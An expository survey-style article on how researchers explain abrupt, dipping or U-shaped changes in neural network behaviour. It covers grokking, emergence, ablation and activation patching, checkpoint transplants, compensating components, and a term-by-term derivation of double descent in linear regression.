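# Explaining sudden and non-monotonic changes in the behaviour of trained neural networks

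## The changes to be explained and what an explanation must do

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function does something useful. Performance averaged over many tasks usually improves smoothly during training, but individual abilities often do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes abilities that show no improvement for a long time and then appear within a short stretch of training, and others that appear and later vanish. To explain such a change, researchers have to find what changed inside the network, show that it caused the new behaviour, and say how much of the behavioural change it accounts for.

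### Training, loss and checkpoints

Training proceeds in steps. Each step computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured a small language model's loss as 3.73 at step 1,000 of training and 2.68 at step 10,000. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the right token therefore rose from about 2.4 per cent to about 6.9 per cent.

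A network can lower its loss on the training data by storing the examples. Researchers therefore also evaluate it on test data, which are examples it was not trained on. A network has generalised if it does well on both sets, and memorised if it does well only on the training data.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training. Much of the work on language models uses Pythia, a family of openly released models in many sizes. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints, with eleven from the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step covers 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run covers about 300 billion. Neighbouring late checkpoints are therefore about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a change that looks instantaneous in the released checkpoints may have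 taken hundreds of steps. For this reason, Dahiya and Blondin trained their own model and saved it every 50 steps around the period that interested them.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. At every token position there is a running sum, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that sum. Two kinds of part do the adding. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings information across in proportion to the weights. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. After the last layer, the sum at any position is:

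final state = starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The network then converts the final state into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference between the correct answer and a chosen wrong one. When the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is 0, the two answers are equally probable. At -1 the correct answer is 0.37 times as probable as the wrong one, and at +3 it is 20 times as probable.

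The final state is a sum, so the logit difference is nearly a sum too, with one term for each part that wrote to the residual stream. It is not exactly a sum because layer normalisation rescales the state. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a given input, this does little more than multiply everything by one number, which changes the size of the terms but leaves them additive.

A circuit is a set of such parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) adds the usual test that the sub-network should closely reproduce the full model's performance on some narrow task. The best-known circuit continues a repeated sequence, such as A B C A B. One head marks each position with the token that came just before it. A second, the induction head, uses those marks to find the token that followed the earlier B,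 which is C, and copies it.

### The shapes of curve

The most familiar case is a jump after a plateau. A small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) soon gets its training sums right but stays near chance on sums it has not seen. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises steeply. This late generalisation is called grokking. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) distinguishes grokking from abrupt learning, in which the training loss itself plateaus and then drops. An explanation of grokking must account for the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising, while an explanation of abrupt learning must account for why the network took so long to fit the data.

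A curve can also dip and recover. A model asked to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should prefer "Mary", and guessing between the two names would be right half the time. Dahiya and Blondin found that the accuracy of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters starts near 50 per cent, falls to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000, and ends close to 100 per cent. The model's loss on ordinary text falls throughout the dip, so it was not getting worse in general.

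Some abilities fade during training. One is in-context learning, where a model uses examples or patterns in the input to do a task, with no change to its parameters. In small transformers trained on synthetic sequences, this ability can arise and then be replaced by answers stored in the parameters, while the training loss is still falling.

The remaining two shapes appear when one compares networks of different sizes. In double descent, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe it in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, the test loss falls as networks grow, rises to a peak as they overfit, and falls again; ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern. In a U-shape across model sizes, medium-sized models do worse than both small and large ones. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, from 1 billion to 540 billion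 parameters, on eleven tasks that others had collected because bigger models did worse on them. On six, performance fell and then rose as model size increased. The recovery can be partial. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that on several of these tasks the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones, and that on one task performance improved with size before it declined.

A comparison across sizes is between separate networks, not between stages of one network that changed. An explanation has to show why a large network, trained from scratch, ended up different from a small one. Tools that compare two checkpoints of one training run help answer that question only indirectly.

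A sharp curve does not imply a sharp change inside the network. In grokking, the circuit that generalises grows gradually during the plateau, before test accuracy rises. Barez and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which many attention heads slowly took on induction-like behaviour, and their combined contributions produced the abrupt rise. The choice of score can also make a curve sharper or flatter.

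### Three senses of "emergent"

Much of the literature calls these changes emergent, a word used in at least three senses. In the first, an ability appears abruptly during training, missing at one checkpoint and present soon after in the same run. In the second, it appears abruptly as model size increases. The 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defined emergent abilities this way, as those that are absent in smaller models, present in large ones, and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. In the third sense, the training data was not chosen to teach the ability, as when a model that learned only to predict text can handle legal reasoning.

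These senses of emergence don't always coincide, since an ability can appear suddenly even when it is trained for directly, as modular addition does in networks trained only on sums, and an ability nobody aimed at could grow gradually. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the size-based sense would apply to nothing if people had only ever trained large models, because nobody would know that small ones fail. It also lists a looser usage, "a property that the model learned from the pre-training data", which covers almost everything a language model does. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases where a network forms new, compressed internal representations, whether or not the change is abrupt.

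Sudden changes during training and sudden changes across model sizes may be connected. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports sharp rises in both cases, even with a continuous score (the probability of the correct token). It attributes the advantage of larger models to learning the relevant attention patterns sooner on average. If so, a small model may lack an ability because its training stopped before the jump.

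### Two questions about any change

An explanation must show which components produce the behaviour at a given checkpoint and why training changed them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most research on circuits covers only what a finished model computes, often using a single checkpoint of a single model, and leaves aside why those computations developed.

The standard experiment on a finished model is ablation, which means removing one component's contribution and measuring what happens. If the behaviour suffers, the network depends on that component now, but this does not show that the component's arrival caused a jump a hundred thousand steps earlier. Components can change function in between. Barez and colleagues mention induction heads that later turn into heads of another type, and algorithms that persist while other components take over implementing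 them. A component can also be left over from earlier in training. Image researchers once took great interest in neurons that respond to a single class of object, because they were easy to interpret. Later work found that such selectivity damaged performance. Biderman and colleagues credit the explanation to a study that followed the neurons through training and found them to be a remnant of its early phase, which would have been hard to guess from the finished network alone.

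Researchers can compare checkpoints by copying a head's late parameters into the early network. If the early network improves, what that head learned was enough to shift the behaviour. This explains the change in terms of components, but not why the head learned that computation or why it did so at that point in training. To find out, researchers have to experiment on training by altering the data, or by holding part of the network fixed while the rest learns, and see whether the change moves or disappears. Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to heads that copy the repeated name when the head that will later suppress it has barely developed. They do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until the network copies the name, or the order may come from the training data.

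### Three grades of explanation

Explanations also differ in how much of the change they account for. Suppose a language model reads "After a week in Lyon, she took the train to the capital of France," and has to name the city. The logit difference, which is the score for Paris minus the score for Lyon, is -1 at an early checkpoint and +3 at a late one. All numbers in this example are invented, and the logit difference is the sum of exactly four contributions.

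| Contribution (invented) | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that copies a city already mentioned | -2.0 | -2.5 | -0.5 |
| MLP block that supplies the capital | 0.0 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Head that lowers cities already mentioned | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Constant preference for the commoner name | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Logit difference | -1.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 |

The weakest grade is a summary statistic that moves with the behaviour. Here it might be the overall size of the weights in the MLP blocks, rising over the same steps as the logit difference. Such a statistic can show when a change happened and sometimes warn of it, but anything else that grew over those steps would track the behaviour equally well. Progress measures are better statistics of this kind. They are computed from the network's internals and move gradually before the behaviour moves abruptly. Researchers usually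 design them around a mechanism they have already worked out, which makes them far more informative than a bare correlation but also means that researchers work backwards. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings comes from runs that had already finished.

A better kind of explanation names a component whose removal alters the behaviour. Removing the MLP block from the late network lowers the logit difference from +3 to -0.5, so the model picks Lyon. This is causal evidence, and it is enough for many purposes. But removing the constant preference also lowers the logit difference, to +2.5, although this preference was the same at both checkpoints and contributed nothing to the change. Ablation at one checkpoint measures what a component adds to performance there, which can be quite different from what it added to the rise. Real results are also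 seldom all-or-nothing. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the suppressing head in the finished 160-million-parameter model with an average, the mean logit difference fell by 2.66 from 3.79, yet the model still chose the right name 78 per cent of the time. Other components must also have contributed, and the ablation does not identify them.

A term-by-term account, such as the table, splits the changed quantity into named contributions that add up to it and shows which of them changed. Here the MLP block contributes 87.5 per cent of the net rise, the head that lowers mentioned cities contributes 25 per cent, and the copying head contributes −12.5 per cent. The negative contribution is easy to miss with other methods because the copying head got worse while the model as a whole got better.

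The invented case is simpler than a real one because removing one contribution leaves the other three unchanged. In a transformer, later layers take the output of earlier layers as input, so removing one part changes the output of later parts, and the effects of separate ablations need not add up to any particular total.

A table can add up correctly and still leave a term unexplained. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a stricter standard that some researchers favour, which requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. They point out that induction heads alone do not meet it, because one would still have to explain how the model recognises that the input is a repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to a prediction. The table also doesn't show why training changed the terms. It would look the same whether the MLP block learned late because few training sentences mention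 capitals or because it could not learn until an earlier layer supplied the word "France".

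## Testing which component causes a change

To show that a component is responsible for a behaviour, researchers alter the component and see what the network does. This is in one respect easier than experimenting in other sciences because, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, researchers know a network's causal structure completely, can read every internal value, and can intervene as often as they like. But the parts have no obvious meaning, and the result of an intervention depends on what researchers substitute for whatever they remove.

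### Ablation

Ablation forces a component to output a replacement value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Let Y(x) be the quantity of interest on input x, such as a logit difference, and let do(A = a′) mean that the researcher has set component A to a′. Then:

total effect = Y(x | do(A = a′)) − Y(x)

Zero ablation sets a′ to zero, mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the component's output on another input. Using a single resampled value gives noisy results, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts.

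In the invented example about the capital of France, zeroing the MLP block takes the logit difference between Paris and Lyon from +3 to −0.5. But suppose the block adds 1 to this difference on average, because Paris is a common answer. Mean ablation then leaves +0.5, and the model still answers Paris. Replacing the block's output with its output on a question about Italy, where it happens to lower the difference by 0.5, gives −1.

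None of these results is the definitive measure of the block's importance, because each method removes something different. Zeroing removes everything the block adds, including what it adds on every prompt, and may give later layers inputs unlike any in training. Averaging removes only what is specific to this prompt. Resampling keeps the block's output realistic but brings in information from the other prompt. Dahiya and Blondin had to avoid this when they tested the heads that copy the repeated name. An output from another prompt might carry a different name, and the model might improve because of that new name rather than because the old one was gone. They therefore replaced each head's output with its average over separate prompts that had no repeated name and covered many names in both orders.

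If performance drops under ablation, the component is necessary at this checkpoint, for these inputs and relative to this replacement.

### Activation patching and causal tracing

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one relevant respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", the clean prompt, and "The Colosseum is in", the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. A third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the stored clean one. If LD is the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome, then:

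recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises LD on the corrupted prompt to −1. The patch has recovered 3 points of the 8-point gap, or 37.5 per cent.

One can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run:

loss of performance = (LD clean − LD patched) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

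If the same head's corrupted output lowers the clean run from +4 to +2, the loss is 25 per cent. The two directions can disagree completely. Imagine two heads that both carry the landmark's location to the last position. In one network either head is enough to produce the right answer, and in another the network needs both. Patching just one head gives these invented results:

| Patch | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
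|---|---|---|
| Clean activation into corrupted run | −4 becomes +4 | −4 stays −4 |
| Corrupted activation into clean run | +4 stays +4 | +4 becomes −4 |

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given what the rest of the network does on the corrupted prompt. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Zhang and Nanda's experiments all patch clean into corrupted. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* patches in the opposite direction to check whole circuits, corrupting every connection outside a proposed circuit. It accepts the smallest circuit found that keeps at least 80 per cent of the model's performance, so up to a fifth of the performance can remain unexplained.

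Causal tracing is a variant that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced to find where a model recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". Instead of writing a second prompt, they corrupted the first by adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. They then restored the clean state at one token position and one layer, left everything else to run on the noisy input, and measured the probability P of the right answer:

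total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or 47 per cent of the total effect. The percentages recovered by restoring different states overlap and need not sum to 100, because the state at layer 16 contains most of what was in layer 15 and restoring it can recover much of the same effect. At the same token, the contribution of the MLP blocks peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

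As a control, Meng and colleagues then restored an early state while freezing the later MLP blocks at that token at their corrupted values, so the restored information could reach the output only by other routes. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. This is better evidence for the middle MLP blocks than the original peak, because it tests whether the information passes through those blocks as well as where restoring a state has an effect.

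Restoring a single MLP layer usually has a small effect, so researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still does this. A peak in a plot of the results shows the effect of restoring the whole window of layers, not just the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the single-layer effects.

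Meng and colleagues also tested their conclusion by changing the weights of one middle MLP layer to insert a new fact. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time on a standard test, but ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 99.6 per cent, so this score is only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism in particular. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raises a more general objection to using edits as a check. A successful edit at the place that tracing picked out does not show that stronger tracing effects predict better edits, that the edit had to be there, or that no other place would have worked better. The best place to edit can differ from the place that tracing picks out. This does not necessarily make the tracing wrong, since an edit can override a fact somewhere other than where the model normally retrieves it.

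### Comparing checkpoints and intervening in training

All of these experiments can be run on one checkpoint. To study a change, researchers can patch an activation from a late checkpoint into an early one on the same prompt, which Dahiya and Blondin call an activation graft. If the early network improves, the late activation was sufficient to improve it on those prompts. But the late network computed that activation, so the graft does not show that the early network could have used the component itself.

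A parameter transplant tests that. Dahiya and Blondin copied the four weight matrices of one attention head, with the biases that belong to it alone, from the last checkpoint into the same head at an early one. The early network then ran normally, and the head had to compute its output from whatever the early network supplied. The usual measure is:

share of gap closed = (LD with transplant − LD early) / (LD late − LD early)

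Transplanting the suppressing head's mature parameters into the immature 160-million-parameter model raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849, closing 35 per cent of the gap to the +3.790 reached at the end of training. Since any mature parameters might help an immature network, Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted eight other heads together, which closed at most 11 per cent of the gap at any of the three model sizes. In a second control, they multiplied the early head's own output by up to 16. The model stayed below chance, so the head had to learn a different computation rather than just strengthen the one it had.

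A successful transplant shows that the component is sufficient to repair the network, but, as with other edits, training may have repaired it mainly in another way. A failed transplant is harder to interpret, because the component may be irrelevant or may depend on inputs that earlier layers do not yet produce.

To find out whether a behaviour needs a component in order to form, researchers have to intervene while the network trains. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, hold chosen activations at set values throughout training and let everything else learn around them, a method they call clamping. They motivate it with a toy model in which three vectors must multiply to give a target. With single numbers in place of the vectors and a target of 1, the loss is:

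loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Training changes a at a rate proportional to bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate starts at about 0.01, as do the rates for b and c, so the loss stays on a plateau until all three have grown, and then drops. Clamping b and c at 1 makes the rate for a equal to 1 − a, which starts at 0.9, so the loss falls smoothly with no plateau. Clamping c alone shortens the plateau but does not remove it.

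The same reasoning also applies to a real network. If supplying one computation in finished form makes the jump happen earlier, the slow learning of that computation was part of what delayed the jump. Singh and colleagues used such clamps to separate the formation of induction heads into three interacting parts. Researchers can also hold a component at zero from the first training step. If the behaviour still forms, it did not need that component to form, even if a normally trained network relies on it heavily. In Singh and colleagues' networks, each second-layer head learned the task when it was the only active head in that layer, though later than the full set did.

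Changing the data or the architecture tests the conditions under which a behaviour forms. Singh and colleagues found that the jump came later when they increased the number of either image classes or labels in their training data. This shows that the timing depends on both properties, but not which components they slow down. The researchers then repeated the changes with parts of the circuit clamped and found that extra classes delayed image matching, while extra labels delayed label copying. Such experiments still produce a new network, which may develop the behaviour in a different way, so their conclusions hold for the training set-up that the researchers varied.

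### Components that cover for one another

Removing a useful layer ought to do at least as much damage as losing that layer's own contribution to the answer, and possibly more, since later layers lose an input as well. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse on most prompts and in most layers. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For every attention and MLP layer they measured the total effect of resample ablation on the logit of the model's most likely next token, and compared it with the direct effect:

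direct effect = Y(x | do(A = a′, every other component keeps its original output)) − Y(x)

Because the final state is a sum, they could estimate the direct effect by converting one layer's output straight into logits while holding the normalisation scale fixed. They defined compensation as the change an ablation causes in the direct contributions of all later layers. The total effect is the direct effect plus the compensation, apart from a small correction for rescaling.

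Suppose, with invented figures, that an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher ablates it, a later attention layer raises its own contribution from 0.5 to 1.6, and an MLP block that had been lowering the logit by 2 now lowers it by only 1. The direct effect of the ablation is −3, but these two changes restore 2.1, so the total effect is only −0.9. The ablation therefore makes the layer look less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests.

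Both kinds of compensation occur in the real model. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks often lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that favoured that token was removed. The relation between direct effect and compensation was strongest at layer 23, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance, and almost all the compensation there came from MLP blocks. Across the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a suspected cause that involves randomly switching off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues do not know what causes the self-repair.

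Backup components make ablation results harder to compare between checkpoints. If ablating a head does less damage at step 100,000 than at step 10,000, the head may contribute less, or another component may now compensate when it is removed. Measuring the head's direct effect on the output at both checkpoints helps to distinguish these possibilities, although it omits the head's effects through later layers.

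Removing a component can also fail to reveal its role even when nothing else changes to compensate. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) attributes this to the definition of cause that these experiments assume, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, it continues when either one is removed, so removing them one at a time misses both. Singh and colleagues found this in their trained networks, where removing any second-layer head except the strongest had almost no effect. When they kept only one head in that layer active at a time, several could do the task well alone.

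The same paper warns against joining separate results into a chain. The answer may depend on an MLP block, and that block on an earlier head, without the answer depending on the head. Researchers who claim a route from the head to the answer have to test the route itself, as Meng and colleagues did when they froze the MLP blocks.

### Choices that change the result

Zhang and Nanda varied the details of activation patching to see how much its results depended on them. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject of a factual prompt produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They suspect that noise does more than remove information. In GPT-2 small, certain heads finish the naming task by attending to the correct name and copying it, and they normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. When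 noise was added to the second mention of the repeated name, these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When that mention was swapped for another name, they kept their usual pattern and attended to the name that was correct in the new sentence. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, they found that swapping gave the sharper peak.

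The choice of score also affects which components are detected, particularly those that work against the right answer. In the corrupted naming prompts, the correct name already had a probability of only 0.03, and since a probability cannot fall below zero, a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One head that other work had shown to be harmful scored −0.022, short of the detection threshold of about −0.027. The head was detected when the score was the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

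Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend using swapped prompts where possible, measuring logit differences rather than probabilities, and testing single layers before windows of layers. They also advise corrupting different words in turn. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three heads that copy the correct name, but when they corrupted the first mention of both names, almost every technique found all three.

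### More than one acceptable circuit

Better controls do not guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to let them check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They scored each candidate circuit by the share of inputs on which its output differed from the full network's:

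circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree / all inputs)

Many different circuits had an error of zero. Even within one circuit, the neurons' activations fitted several incompatible sets of logical steps. Méloux and colleagues also started from a proposed algorithm and looked for neurons that carried it out. XOR can be computed in more than one way. One can check that at least one input is true and then rule out both being true, or look for each input being true without the other. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

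A difference between the circuits found at two checkpoints during training may therefore come from the search method rather than a change in the network. At each checkpoint, the search may have returned one of many circuits that would have passed. Researchers can guard against this by testing the early circuit in the late network and the late circuit in the early one before concluding that the network has changed.

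Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Researchers can accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it, even if it isn't unique. They can also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The networks Méloux and colleagues studied were tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. The first reply is much less useful for explaining how a network developed, because two circuits that predict the finished network equally well may imply different accounts of what formed first during training.

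Other researchers have tried to measure whether the methods are improving. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track compares methods for finding circuits. The best methods either estimated each connection's importance from gradients or other attributions, or learned which connections to mask. The other track compares methods for finding where a model represents a chosen variable. A method trained with labelled examples of the variable did best, while features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into more readable parts, did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. The competition scored circuits over a range of sizes, so the results did not depend on a single cut-off such as 80 per cent. Entrants did well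 by combining several methods and by discarding components whose measured contribution was unstable. These are improvements in locating circuits, but neither track tests whether a component accounts for a change between two checkpoints.

### Following a component through training

A transplant from one checkpoint to another copies an attention head into the head with the same number, which may have had a different function at the time. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* examined whether heads change function during training in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks including choosing between two names. At each checkpoint, the study searched for a circuit, scored its attention heads for known functions, such as copying a name or making the model less likely to output a repeated word, and added up the scores for each function.

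These functions appeared at about the same time as the abilities they support, or just before. Late in training, some heads lost their function and others took it over, but performance held steady and the overall algorithm for choosing the name stayed the same. A head's function does not determine whether it helps performance. The heads that suppress repeated words hurt performance in GPT-2 small, where they make the correct name less likely, but improve it in Pythia, where they make the wrong name less likely.

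Dahiya and Blondin chose their suppressing head by its importance in the finished model and traced it back through training, so they can date when that head began suppressing. Their trace would miss an earlier head that did the same job and later stopped. Tracking the function across all heads would catch such a head, but it relies on scores for attention patterns and outputs, and a head can score well without the model's answer depending on it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reduces that risk by scoring only heads inside the circuit for the task. However, these circuits are generally not meaningful at early checkpoints, where the model still does the task badly, and those checkpoints matter most for explaining a jump.

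## The peak in test error called double descent

In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. In the simplest case, linear regression, researchers can write out the error exactly as a short sum, and a single term produces the peak. This explanation doesn't require searching through a trained network, where several circuits can be acceptable explanations of one behaviour.

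### Where the peak appears

Classical statistics predicts only the first fall in test error and the rise that follows. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns in the data, and the resulting error is called bias. A model with more parameters can also fit the accidents of its training sample, so its predictions would change a good deal with another sample, which is called variance. The best size should therefore lie in between, but large neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.

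In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) combined the two observations in one curve and named it double descent. The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model first fits all its training data exactly. In one experiment, they computed N random features of each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits and trained only the weights on those features. As N increased, the test error first followed the classical U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. A small neural network trained on 4,000 images with ten classes had its threshold at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class.

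Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave the same shape, so the peak is not unique to neural networks. It had already appeared in work on linear models from the late 1980s, according to Stephenson and Lee (2021) in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found double descent in modern image classifiers and in transformers trained to translate. They also found that it can occur during training as well as with increasing model size, so the test error of a large network can fall, rise and fall again in a single run. Adding training data can even worsen test performance, because a larger dataset takes a larger model to fit, which moves the peak towards larger models. For some sizes of transformer, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000.

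To bring these cases together, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T:

EMC(T) = the largest number of examples n on which T reaches an average training error of at most ε

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε. A bigger network or a longer training run raises the EMC, and the paper expects that this can increase test error when the EMC is close to the number of training examples. The paper acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose ε, which it sets to 0.1, or to determine how close is close enough for this to happen. The hypothesis predicts roughly where a peak will occur but doesn't explain what causes it.

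### The linear case, term by term

*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona et al., 2023) derives the peak with little more than linear algebra. Suppose there are N training examples with D features each. The examples form the rows of a matrix X, and their targets form a vector Y. The model predicts x·β for an input x, where β is a vector of D parameters. The threshold therefore lies at N = D.

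With at least as many examples as features, least squares normally has one solution. With fewer, infinitely many choices of β fit the data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest of them:

N ≥ D: β = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

N < D: β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

Let β\* be the parameters with the lowest possible test error, and let E be the vector of their residuals on the training targets, so that Y = Xβ\* + E. The residuals can come from random noise, a curved relationship or a missing feature.

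The last ingredient is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into separate directions:

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_R u_R v_Rᵀ

Each v_r is a direction in feature space. The singular value σ_r measures how much the training examples vary along it, u_r has one entry per example and records how that variation is spread over the examples, and R is the number of directions with any variation at all. The vectors v_r and u_r all have length 1. Substituting this into the solutions above gives the difference between the model's prediction and the ideal one:

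N ≥ D: error = Σ_r (1/σ_r)(x·v_r)(u_r·E)

N < D: error = Σ_r (1/σ_r)(x·v_r)(u_r·E) + x·(Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X − I)β\*

Here I is the identity matrix. The extra term below N = D is the bias. With fewer examples than features, the training data doesn't vary along some directions. The smallest solution has zero slope along them, so the model's prediction omits whatever they would have added.

This sum explains the peak in test error. A direction adds a large error when the training examples hardly vary along it (1/σ_r is large), the residuals happen to line up with it (u_r·E is large), and the test input extends far along it (x·v_r is large). The model has then estimated a slope from a tiny, noisy variation and must use that slope to extrapolate a long way.

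Suppose a model has three features and three training examples, the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.05, every projection x·v_r is 1, and every overlap u_r·E is 0.1. The three error terms are then 0.033, 0.1 and 2, so the third direction supplies 94 per cent of the error. The table adds invented values for fewer and more examples, using the same projections and overlaps. It gives β\* a slope of 0.5 in the direction that two examples leave unseen.

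| | 2 examples | 3 examples | 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 2.5, 0.8 | 3, 1, 0.05 | 6, 5, 4 |
| First direction | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Second direction | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Third direction | unseen | 2.000 | 0.025 |
| Bias | −0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | −0.335 | 2.133 | 0.062 |
| Squared error | 0.11 | 4.55 | 0.004 |

The smallest nonzero singular value tends to be lowest at the threshold for a geometric reason. A single example varies in one direction and leaves the singular values of all the others at exactly zero, so those directions add nothing to the sum. A second example usually overlaps with the first, so it adds less variation in a new direction than its own length. When only one free direction is left, the next example is unlikely to point largely along it, so that direction's singular value usually starts small. It grows as further examples add variation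 in that direction.

### Removing the factors one at a time

The formula is an identity, but real datasets need not combine all three factors, so Schaeffer and colleagues tested one synthetic dataset and three real ones (Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy). Test error peaked at the threshold in all four. They then ablated each factor separately. To remove the small singular values, they set every value below a cutoff to zero. To keep test inputs away from the poorly sampled directions, they projected the inputs onto the leading directions. To remove the residuals, they fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and replaced every target with that model's prediction.

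The 2023 paper reports that each of the three ablations prevented the peak. A later version, *Double Descent Demystified* (ICLR Blogposts), reports that the first two make the peak shrink or disappear, while removing the residuals always eliminates it. Schaeffer remarks on his website that the literature emphasises the small singular values, which are not enough on their own to cause the peak.

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) shows that double descent in prediction error is impossible in a fixed-design setting, where the test inputs are the training inputs and only the noise in the labels is new. This follows from the formula because, for a training input, x·v_r equals σ_r times an entry of u_r, so the small singular value cancels and the error does not blow up.

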